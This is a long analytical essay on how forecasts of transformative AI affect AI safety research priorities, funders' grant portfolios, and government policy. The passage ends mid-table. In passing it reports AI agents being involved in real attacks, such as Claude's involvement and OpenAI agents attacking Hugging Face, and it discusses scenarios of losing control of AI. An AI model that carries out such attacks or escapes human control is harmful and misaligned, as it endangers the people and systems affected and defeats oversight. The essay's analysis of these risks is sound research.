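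Amodei (2026) outlined such a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic's strategy has not changed but that "now everything is happening faster". He proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself, testing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies, rather than a full stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. If the speed limits worked, they would give slow research projects more time. Anthropic is therefore choosing quicker interpretability research while also trying to delay the point at which it is needed.

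### Betting on theory with little time

Worry that time is short has led other organisations towards theory. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, says there is "a limited window" in which people will settle the basic architecture and norms for superintelligence, and it is responding by working on formal foundations. The founders, who include cryptographers, want to define precisely what "safe" means and then design systems that provably meet that definition under stated assumptions, as cryptography did for secret communication.

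RESI argues that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of failures is absent. An 18-month limit would rule out most of this research if people had to do it all themselves. But if the window for changing designs closes once everyone has settled on one, a safe alternative that arrives later is worth little, which makes starting early more important. RESI depends on its definitions being ready before then, but modern cryptography took decades to develop.

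Resolution, a new research organisation with a $160 million grant, is betting on theory combined with research automation, which is close to what Nesov proposed. The bet depends more on whether AI can do good theoretical work that people can check than on when transformative AI arrives.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was for researchers to build mathematical models of parts of the world, such as an electricity grid, and an AI system that could prove, within such a model, that another AI's actions would stay within safe limits.

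In late 2025 ARIA dropped the second phase of the machine-learning work, which would have given £18 million to a single organisation, and broadened its work on the mathematical tools. By then general-purpose models had become much better at mathematics and code, which weakened the case for training a specialised system. Faster AI progress favoured the programme's more theoretical work because companies were already building a substitute for the specialised system.

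### MIRI's move to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had spent two decades on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, including much of the early work on agent foundations. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities would be policy, communication and research, in that order. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Later that year it stopped supporting its agent foundations team, and it built up a group to study how governments could enforce a halt.

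MIRI gave no date for the arrival of such AI. It argued that alignment research was moving much too slowly compared with AI capabilities, so almost any plausible date would be too soon. A somewhat later forecast would therefore not have changed its conclusion.

Two other changes might have been enough to move an organisation with long timelines into policy. MIRI had said in 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, its leaders found the public and politicians much more willing to listen than they had expected.

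An international treaty can easily take longer than a research project, but a successful halt would also push back the deadline. Resolution and MIRI can therefore agree that time is short but disagree about whether automated research or a halt is more likely to work.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer exists, had the clearest deadline in any of these plans. OpenAI set it up in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

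OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run many copies of it. The team's four-year deadline was short for a problem of this size, and it counted on automation to speed up the research. It published early work on whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI funded outside researchers working on related problems.

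Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. He went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic.

The four years would end in July 2027. The team lasted only ten months, so its history provides little evidence about whether four years was enough. It does suggest that planners should consider how long the organisation will keep supporting a project, as well as when transformative AI will arrive. If the chance of losing support is 30% a year, a four-year project has only a 24% chance of keeping that support to the end, even if transformative AI is certain not to arrive first.

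### What else changed at the same time

None of these documents can show how much of a change in strategy came from a shorter horizon. As an invented example, suppose that fully understanding neural networks would be worth 100 units, take eight years and have a 10% chance of success. Quick safety work would be worth 5 units, take one year and have a 50% chance. Transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and any work unfinished when it arrives is worthless. The first row of the table gives the expected values, and each later row changes only one number from the first.

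| What changes | Full understanding | Quick safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| The yearly chance of transformative AI rises to 28% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Poor results lower the chance of full understanding to 4% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| New incidents double the value of quick work | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to make quick work the better choice, so an outsider who sees only that a team has switched can't tell which change was responsible. At Anthropic, all three kinds of change happened within about a year: forecasts shortened, a complete account of a model proved difficult while translation into text worked, and Claude was involved in real attacks.

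The influence of commercial needs is harder to assess. A company needs to audit its models before it can release them responsibly, and it has to explain incidents to customers and governments. Quick interpretability work helps with both. The Google team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to the company, and says it has a lot of autonomy. Several researchers outside the AI companies had recommended broadly the same approach, which makes the denial more believable. But employees may not notice how much their surroundings affect their choices. Working at Google gives the team access to the newest models, which makes research on those models more attractive.

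Both interpretability teams moved from pursuing full understanding to practical work. Google's did so during 2025, when Kokotajlo's forecast was moving later, and Anthropic's over the following year, when forecasts shortened sharply. If shorter timelines had been the main cause, the Google team would have had less reason to move when it did. Its members also say they would keep most of the approach even if AGI were 20 years away. Timelines were therefore probably not decisive for the Google team, although the extra weight it put on a horizon of two to five years may have affected which practical problems it chose.

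The comparison is weak because the two teams read each other's work and face many of the same pressures. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google document a year before he wrote Anthropic's. Teams also choose whether to publish their reasons. One researcher, who had been sceptical of interpretability for years, thanked the Google team for writing its reasons down and remarked, "Most people pivot quietly." Organisations that kept their long-term research despite shorter forecast timelines had even less reason to announce anything, so published documents probably make changes of direction look more common than they are.

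## What grant portfolios show

An organisation can change its plans without explaining why, but many of its funders publish their grants. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years should prefer work that produces results quickly, so it should be possible to estimate her planning horizon from her grants. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that nothing else affects her choices.

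### From shares to a horizon

Suppose a grantmaker sorts her grants into those that pay off within two years, in two to five years, and after more than five years, with typical lags of one, four and ten years. Suppose also that she values the three groups equally if they pay off before transformative AI arrives, and that each doubling of a group's funding adds the same amount of good. She then does best to fund each group in proportion to its chance of paying off in time.

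| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Within two years | Two to five years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| 13% | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| 28% | 70% | 26% | 4% |

An outsider who saw a portfolio split of 51% for quick projects, 34% for medium-term ones and 15% for long-term ones could infer a yearly chance of 13%, or even odds within five years. This assumes that applications in each group were equally good, but the funder may have received few good long-term ones. If the long-term applications were half as good as the quick ones, and the medium-term ones about 80% as good, the same split would imply a yearly chance of only 6%, or even odds within about eleven years.

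Other donors can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the field has $200 million, half from her and half from a donor who funds only quick work. Even if she puts the yearly chance of AI's arrival at 13%, she should give only 3% of her own money to quick work and 29% to the slowest. Someone looking at her portfolio would think she expects AI much later than she does, because she is filling the gaps the other donor leaves.

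The length of a grant doesn't reliably show how far ahead the funder is planning. A two-year grant can pay for the start of a ten-year project, and a funder may keep grants short to check progress before renewing them.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical funding for a year or two. His team also looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. A small share of grants for technical research in those years is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy expected the research to arrive too late.

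### Coefficient Giving's sixfold increase

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| Work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by early autumn |

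It committed $352 million of the AI money in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The categories are too broad to sort by how long the work takes to have an effect. Field-building made up over 40% of the 2025 total if the first row includes all of the $150 million that the field-building team gave away that year. Some of the programmes it funded place people in jobs within months, while others lead to a doctorate.

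Coefficient gives two main reasons for the increase. Its staff, like many experts, now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donations and want organisations to be ready for it, since hiring and planning take time whatever the budget.

Growth in the other programmes suggests that the second reason matters a lot. Biosecurity spending grew at least fivefold over the same period. Coefficient also raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, almost a sixfold increase, and called this a one-off surge. If funding for these charities grows about as fast as funding for AI safety, shorter AI timelines can't be the whole explanation for either. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a belief that AI could transform global health also influenced the GiveWell decision, according to *Coefficient Giving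 just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*.

The same post reports that Coefficient halved its threshold for funding, from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. A funder's threshold may be better evidence of how she compares present and future spending than her mix of projects. Funding a project half as good as last year's weakest makes sense only if she expects the money to achieve even less later. But the threshold doesn't show whether she expects this because transformative AI will have arrived or because other donors will have funded the best projects.

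Coefficient describes four of its recent AI grants in some detail. It approved $160 million for Resolution, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Redwood and Epoch do work that people can use almost immediately. The share of this money that went to slow projects depends mainly on how long Resolution's research takes. It is about 55% if the research takes many years, but about 3% if AI speeds it up enough to deliver within two years.

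Coefficient plans for more than one horizon. Its Short Timelines Special Projects team looks for work that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, while teams organised by subject hedge across different dates. In a spring hiring notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote that there were "quite plausibly only a few years" left to prepare, but its leadership also thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines are long. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research sought both safety techniques for AI agents near human level and techniques that might still work for superintelligence.

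### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* argues that AI needs institutions like those in aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Coefficient Giving sees talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty for referring successful founders.

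Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the project lists three sizes of grant. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Larger grants can exceed $200 million.

Kokotajlo's November forecast gives at least a 63% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before a 36-month grant ends, and Erdil's gives about 27%. A funder who feels short of time can still have reason to back a new organisation, because it can start producing results long before the grant runs out. Founders whose work is going well can also apply for more money after three months. The 36 months therefore limit how long Coefficient commits itself, and are only weak evidence of when it expects results.

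Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers. To give away $1 billion a year, each would have to handle about $17 million to $33 million. If a small grant takes nearly as long to investigate as a large one, busy grantmakers have good reason to favour large grants to organisations they already know. Such organisations can usually produce results quickly, so a staff shortage could make a funder appear to have a short planning horizon.

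Coefficient's public grants database may also be incomplete. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought the database might lack as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If half of the spending is missing and quick projects make up 50% of the recorded spending, their true share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

### Funders with shorter and longer horizons

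The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, fast grants. It made more than 820 of them after 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. EA Funds, which manages several charitable funds, is closing the fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. The new fund will mostly make grants of under $150,000 to new projects in technical safety and AI governance, and expects many of these projects to fail.

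The new fund's urgency comes partly from the timing of other donors' giving. EA Funds cites an argument by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether there are enough organisations to use the coming money. A donor who thinks transformative AI is twenty years away could still accept that deadline.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also supports many AI safety organisations, mostly through yearly funding rounds. Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) for policy work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It warned that time to act was running out and promised decisions within eight weeks.

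Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme is named for a much later date. It asks researchers to imagine that AI has benefited society by 2050 and to work on the problems people had to solve first. *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page, puts the combined funding for AI2050 and a second programme on AI safety at $135 million. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund has an even longer horizon. It invests donations so that future trustees can spend them when the need or opportunity is greatest, perhaps centuries from now.

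| Funder or programme | Stated horizon | Grant length or size | Favoured work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's short-timelines team | The next few years | Varies by project | New initiatives that help if AI arrives soon |
| Project Tailwind | No date | 9–18 or 18–36 months; no stated length for the largest | New AI safety organisations |
| Transformative AI Fund | 12–18 months to prepare for new money | Typically under $150,000 | Early-stage research and governance |
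| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No single date | Mostly yearly rounds | General support for organisations |
| Astralis Foundation | A closing window | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Policy work in middle powers |
| AI2050 | 2050 | Fellowships of a few years | Academic research on beneficial AI |
| Patient Philanthropy Fund | Decades to centuries | Invests first, gives later | Whatever turns out to matter most |

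AI2050 has a horizon more than twenty years away, but its grants last only a few years, so a researcher could receive much the same grant from AI2050 as from a funder who expects transformative AI in 2029. By contrast, a donor has little reason to use the Patient Philanthropy Fund unless she expects money to remain useful for a long time.

The economist Philip Trammell has long argued for patience. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* summarised his view as saying that we probably don't live at the most important time in history and should save for that time. The commenter thought that if donors had listened to Trammell, they might have saved much of the money from FTX. But Bankman-Fried's fortune was mostly in his own companies and their tokens, so waiting would have protected the money only if someone had first moved it into other assets.

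### A change of focus in career advice

Advisers can also steer careers toward particular problems. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find work with a large social impact, announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI might arrive by 2030. It had ranked AI as one of the most pressing problems since 2016, so the announcement mainly increased the share of its effort that went to AI. It kept its older advice on other problems online, which made the decision easier to reverse.

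80,000 Hours now recommends grantmaking as a career. Its review, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, says that much of the new money could take years to spend because grantmaking capacity is limited, while transformative AI is approaching rapidly. According to Coefficient's hiring notice, each of its grantmakers is responsible for at least $10 million a year on average, and many handle far more in their first year. Because grantmakers can direct large sums within their first year, the job suits a short planning horizon much better than a doctorate does. But Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the review draws on interviews with Coefficient's staff, so the two organizations' agreement isn't independent evidence about which careers are best.

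### Money from AI company shares

Much of the expected money comes from Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources, all paid in shares.

| Source | Approximate value | When people can spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at about $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
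| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The delays come from lockups, periods after a listing when insiders may not sell. Most holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to 365, though both periods could be shorter if the company times its results well. The founders' pledge is voluntary, and they can withdraw it. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money to charities.

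As a rough calculation, suppose charities need two years to turn a donation into results. On Kokotajlo's forecast, money given today has at most a 52% chance of producing results before AI surpasses every human expert, and money given in mid-May 2027 has at most a 45% chance. On Erdil's forecast, the chances are at most 81% and 77%. The lockup reduces the chance of timely results by less than the two years of hiring and research that follow, so a donor in a hurry would gain more by helping charities prepare than by getting her shares a few months earlier.

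*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues for donors who can give early. It claims that the discount rate on donations is extremely high because a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't buy in 2028. Some of these are political opportunities, such as those before the US midterm elections, which are now over. The post also calls for donors to fund risky early projects and back public campaigns under their own names.

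Others doubt that the money will move quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks, though, that the sense of danger around AI should make this group act more urgently. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, said spending charitable money is hard. In October, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) suggested that wealthy donors hand over much of their giving to others.

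Letting other people distribute a funder's money also has risks. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) wrote in November that the mood reminded him of 2022, when FTX's charitable fund gave many people budgets to distribute on its behalf. He asked which grants had done the most harm and how a new round could avoid the same mistakes. A bad grant can do more harm than the loss of the money if it damages trust in the field, and a donor with a two-year horizon might be tempted to ignore that damage.

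Anthropic's own gifts so far don't clearly fit any one timeline. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A company has reasons to be generous to its neighbours and to workers who fear its products, so the size of these gifts doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic cares mostly about near-term effects.

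### If AI shares fall

The value of the pledges changes quickly. Sataua (2026) based the estimate in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* on the private share price in late October. At the listing price, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares were about 45% above the listing price, which makes the pledge worth roughly $162 billion. Its value had doubled in under six weeks without any increase in the number of shares pledged.

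Funders who have never worked at an AI company are also exposed. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient, hold a lot of AI investments. Even outside scrutiny of the companies depends partly on their success. Redwood helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that future funding for such work depends on AI companies' valuations.

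If a crash also means slower AI progress, safety work gets more time and less money. A commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether this might be fine, because funding could be worth much less in that world. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule suggests the opposite, since an extra dollar does more good when total funding is small.

Suppose the field keeps all its money in AI shares, which will either double or lose 80% of their value. It will have ten times as much to spend after a boom as after a crash, so on the logarithmic rule each dollar does ten times as much good after a crash. A small donor who moves one dollar from AI shares into cash gives up a dollar if the shares double and saves 80 cents if they crash. Those 80 cents do as much good as eight dollars would after a boom, so she should make the move if she thinks a crash is more than about 11% likely.

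That is close to the 10% estimate that one of Chen's commenters quoted. But if the boom also brings transformative AI sooner and effort then has three times the leverage, as Levin assumes, the donor should diversify only if she puts the chance of a crash above 27%.

Share prices can also fall when AI progress hasn't slowed. Chen gives the example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival. On 23 November, Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose by about 6%, so one company's share price isn't a forecast of AI progress. If Anthropic lost most of its value while its competitors carried on, safety funders would have far less money and no extra time. Slow projects would lose their funding without gaining the years they need, and quick ones would compete for the remaining money.

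## Policy papers and government risk planning

Two AI forecasts published in April 2025 led to very different policy advice. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. It called for governments to rely mainly on ordinary regulation and on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, said people could lose control of AI within a few years and called for governments to prepare for an emergency.

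### What each side expects and recommends

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method from building products with it and getting people to use them. The later steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help in spotting a case early. The benefits of electricity were also slow to arrive, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, those benefits still hardly showed in productivity statistics.

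If AI spreads at that pace, Narayanan and Kapoor expect its most important harms to be familiar ones such as inequality, surveillance and job losses in particular occupations. They oppose nonproliferation (limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download). They doubt governments could enforce such limits, because the knowledge is already widespread. They also fear that if everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone at once.

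The *AI 2027* team expects progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* (2025), they warned that humanity's fate might be sealed in only two years. They wanted companies to disclose what their internal models could do and to publish safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system won't cause a catastrophe. They also wanted the United States and China to coordinate, and to slow development if necessary.

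| | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* team |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effects | Over decades | Within years of AI automating AI research |
| Main bottleneck | Adoption and real-world testing | The abilities of AI itself |
| Ranked high | Defences against attacks, competition, widely available AI | Disclosure, safety cases, a US–China agreement |
| Ranked low | Licensing, bans on downloadable models | Leaving the outcome to a race between companies |

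Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, most of the calculations by Levin, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley are no use to a minister. In their view, she should choose policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if her assumptions are wrong, rather than multiply probabilities to get from forecast to policy.

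Some of their own advice fails that test. They divide resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies. The fourth includes encouraging companies to release open models. They admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and say governments should be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that follows this advice is relying on superintelligence not being close, whether or not it writes down a probability.

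### How the advice changed

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in *Asterisk*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if it arrived within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed.

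All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than in April. They agreed on this for about a year, but by November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument that the economy will change slowly gives no reason to expect misuse to arrive slowly, because businesses have to reorganise before they gain much from AI and criminals don't. They base their case for resilience on defenders being able to use the same tools as attackers. For example, software that finds security flaws far faster than people do has been freely available for years, and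 it became a standard defensive tool. They still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help for a short time.

They have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is some evidence of that, but it doesn't show that hospitals or factories will adopt AI any faster.

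The AI Futures Project first prepared for a short deadline and later tried to delay it. Marsh's guest post on the project's blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), described four plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses it for safety research. In Plans C and D, companies race with little government involvement, and the leading company worries a lot about alignment only in Plan C. Marsh thought Plan A was the best of the four and the least likely.

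In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a full version of Plan A, which it introduced in *AI 2040*. In this scenario an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force companies to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about concentrated power. If the agreement held, an eight-year research project started now would finish about five years before superintelligence.

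Even in this slower future, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. One reader thought the politics were the plan's weak point. He wrote that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that a government that came to fear superintelligence might take over the AI companies, a possibility the plan doesn't consider.

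### Short timelines to AGI, long timelines to its effects

Ajeya Cotra argues on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that disputes about AI policy are "secretly still mostly about timelines". A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century away. Now even many sceptics expect something they call AGI within ten years, but they expect it to change the physical world slowly, if at all.

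Cotra suggests imagining that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would then make in each calendar year. In the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months, then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. In the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories and supply chains behind it, which takes a few years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or to keep its old pace instead of stalling.

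The speed of change after AGI affects how much a lead over a rival matters. If physical technology advances 100 years in each calendar year, a country six months ahead has weapons 50 years more advanced. If it advances at twice the old pace, the same lead makes the weapons one year more advanced. The speed of change also affects whether slow policies are useful. Suppose two ministers both expect AGI in 2028, and a new safety regulator would take five years to become effective. The minister who expects upheaval by 2029 has no use for the regulator, while the one who expects change to take 20 years would have it in place for most of that time.

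Cotra's argument explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two are about speed, and a third is about whether to prepare for risks that aren't immediate. The other three are about whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea, whether people can control AI that isn't aligned, and whether governments can set "speculative" risks aside.

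The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he still thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Their disagreement is about liberty, so agreeing on a date for AGI wouldn't settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions tend to grow and burden people who have done no harm. In the 1990s the US government put export controls on encryption software because criminals might use it. It later rolled them back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

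### Planning for one date

In 2022, Campos proposed having one governance strategy for AGI before 2030 and another for AGI after it. A commenter objected that, with so much uncertainty, it was hard to defend having "a timeline" at all instead of a probability distribution. The commenter added that moving the median by two years might change the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. The commenter preferred to ask which strategies would turn out to have helped if AGI arrived in 2030, and worried that people who treat a forecast as a single date will take gambles that succeed only if that date is right.

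The estimate of a few percentage points is about right when the median is distant, but too low when it is near. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, moving the median from ten years away to twelve changes the probability that AGI arrives by any given date by at most 7 points. Moving it from three years to five changes that probability by as much as 19 points. The objection was therefore stronger in 2022 than it is for someone who now expects AGI within a few years.

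Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution of AGI arrival dates, and gave AI safety work in China as an example of what they should fund in case AGI comes late. He thought planning for the whole distribution was too much for an individual or even most organisations, and that they would do better to pick a date and aim to solve their part of the problem by then. This resembles Ord's advice to specialise.

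In the thread, lags also differ widely within one area of policy. Engineers would have to develop safety checks for AI chips, governments would have to require them, and the new chips would then take several years to replace most of the old ones. Campos replied that governments could monitor large training runs without changing the chips. Marsh makes a similar distinction. US intelligence agencies could start a registry of the world's AI chips right away, partly because data centres are large and run hot. Refitting data centres to run approved models but not train new ones would first require research, then a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

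### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. This could help in the short run because it leaves Chinese companies with less computing power. But it also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, so the policy could do harm over a longer horizon. By the 2030s, American controls might have little effect on China.

Suppose the controls do one unit of good if transformative AI arrives within six years, while China is still short of chips, and do harm if it arrives later. The table shows the controls' expected value for three sizes of harm. It uses the yearly chances of arrival implied by the forecasts of Kokotajlo (at least 28%), Erdil (about 10%) and Ord (about 5.5%), and treats the three forecasters' milestones as the same.

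| Forecast | Chance of arrival within six years | Harm half as large as the good | Equally large | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 86% | +0.79 | +0.72 | +0.58 |
| Erdil | 47% | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.59 |
| Ord | 29% | −0.07 | −0.42 | −1.14 |

The controls are worth having in every column on Kokotajlo's forecast and in none on Ord's. On Erdil's, the answer depends on how much harm a stronger Chinese chip industry would do and on the six years China is assumed to need to catch up, which is an invented figure. If China needed ten years, the controls would come out ahead on Erdil's forecast even with equal harm, at +0.30. Marsh doesn't say when China might catch up, so a government can't use his arguments to decide which row to care about.

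Marsh thinks the controls are probably useful if AI arrives soon and the US government is following Plan B, because a bigger lead leaves more time for safety research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also favours a longer lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the institute's 2026 recommendations, includes extending the US lead over China to gain time and negotiating leverage.

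There are objections to the controls even on a short horizon. They encourage smuggling, and a hidden stock of chips would make an agreement harder to verify. A longer lead could also make Washington less willing to agree to one. If China is the reluctant side, pressure may get it to negotiate, but if both sides nearly want a deal, making the race safer for one of them could prevent it. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether the controls are good or bad overall. The Institute for Progress wants both a longer lead and more options for cooperation, but on Marsh's reasoning a longer lead could reduce those options, so "low-regret" seems too generous a label.

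Narayanan and Kapoor call export controls a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. They doubt that the controls can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long, since freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project put Chinese models about four months behind on one combined benchmark but suspected that the true gap was larger. It also thought 12% was still a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. China has stayed close to the front with so few chips, which suggests that controls don't produce a long lead, though nobody knows how close it would be with more chips.

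Whether a few months matter depends on Cotra's question of how fast technology will advance. Three extra months could be decisive to someone who expects centuries of technological progress in a single year, but someone who expects decades of gradual change would see little value in them and consider a rival chip industry a serious drawback.

Marsh is more hopeful about two variations. One is to let China buy chips with a built-in way to verify where they are or what they are doing, so that trade would make a later agreement easier. The other is to restrict the machines that make chips, which slows China's efforts to replace American chips. Even this restriction could backfire in the long run if China learned to build the machines itself.

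### Official risk assessments

Governments also choose a horizon when they assess national risks. The UK's National Risk Register mainly covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious events over two years and of accidents and natural hazards over five. The register classifies AI as a chronic risk, a lasting pressure that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security, although AI can also make some acute risks worse. In 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers these pressures, including AI, over the medium to long term.

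Whether a risk is classified as acute or chronic affects what officials do. For an acute risk, they describe a reasonable worst case and plan an emergency response to it. For a chronic risk, they mostly change strategy and policy. The second approach suits the world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it fits badly with the *AI 2027* team's view that a government might have to respond within weeks to a system that a company can no longer control.

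A short assessment window isn't a good reason to leave out such an emergency. On Ord's forecast, transformative AI has about an 11% chance of arriving within two years and a 25% chance within five. On Erdil's, the chances of reaching his milestone in the same periods are 19% and 41%. Most of those arrivals might be harmless, but officials plan for many events that are much less likely. They could keep AI on the chronic list and add a loss-of-control scenario to the acute one.

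The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, looks ahead to 2030. It covers scenarios in which progress slows down, continues at its recent pace or speeds up, and it doesn't recommend particular policies. The next four years contain 73% of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast, but only 34% in Erdil's and 20% in Ord's. A government that relied on this report alone would learn little about the later years when Ord and Erdil think AI is most likely to have its largest effects.

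### Measures that suit both forecasts

The joint essay lists several policies that its authors would support whichever forecast is right, though the reasons for supporting each one still depend on the planning horizon.

| Measure | Use if AI changes the world within years | Use if change takes decades |
|---|---|---|
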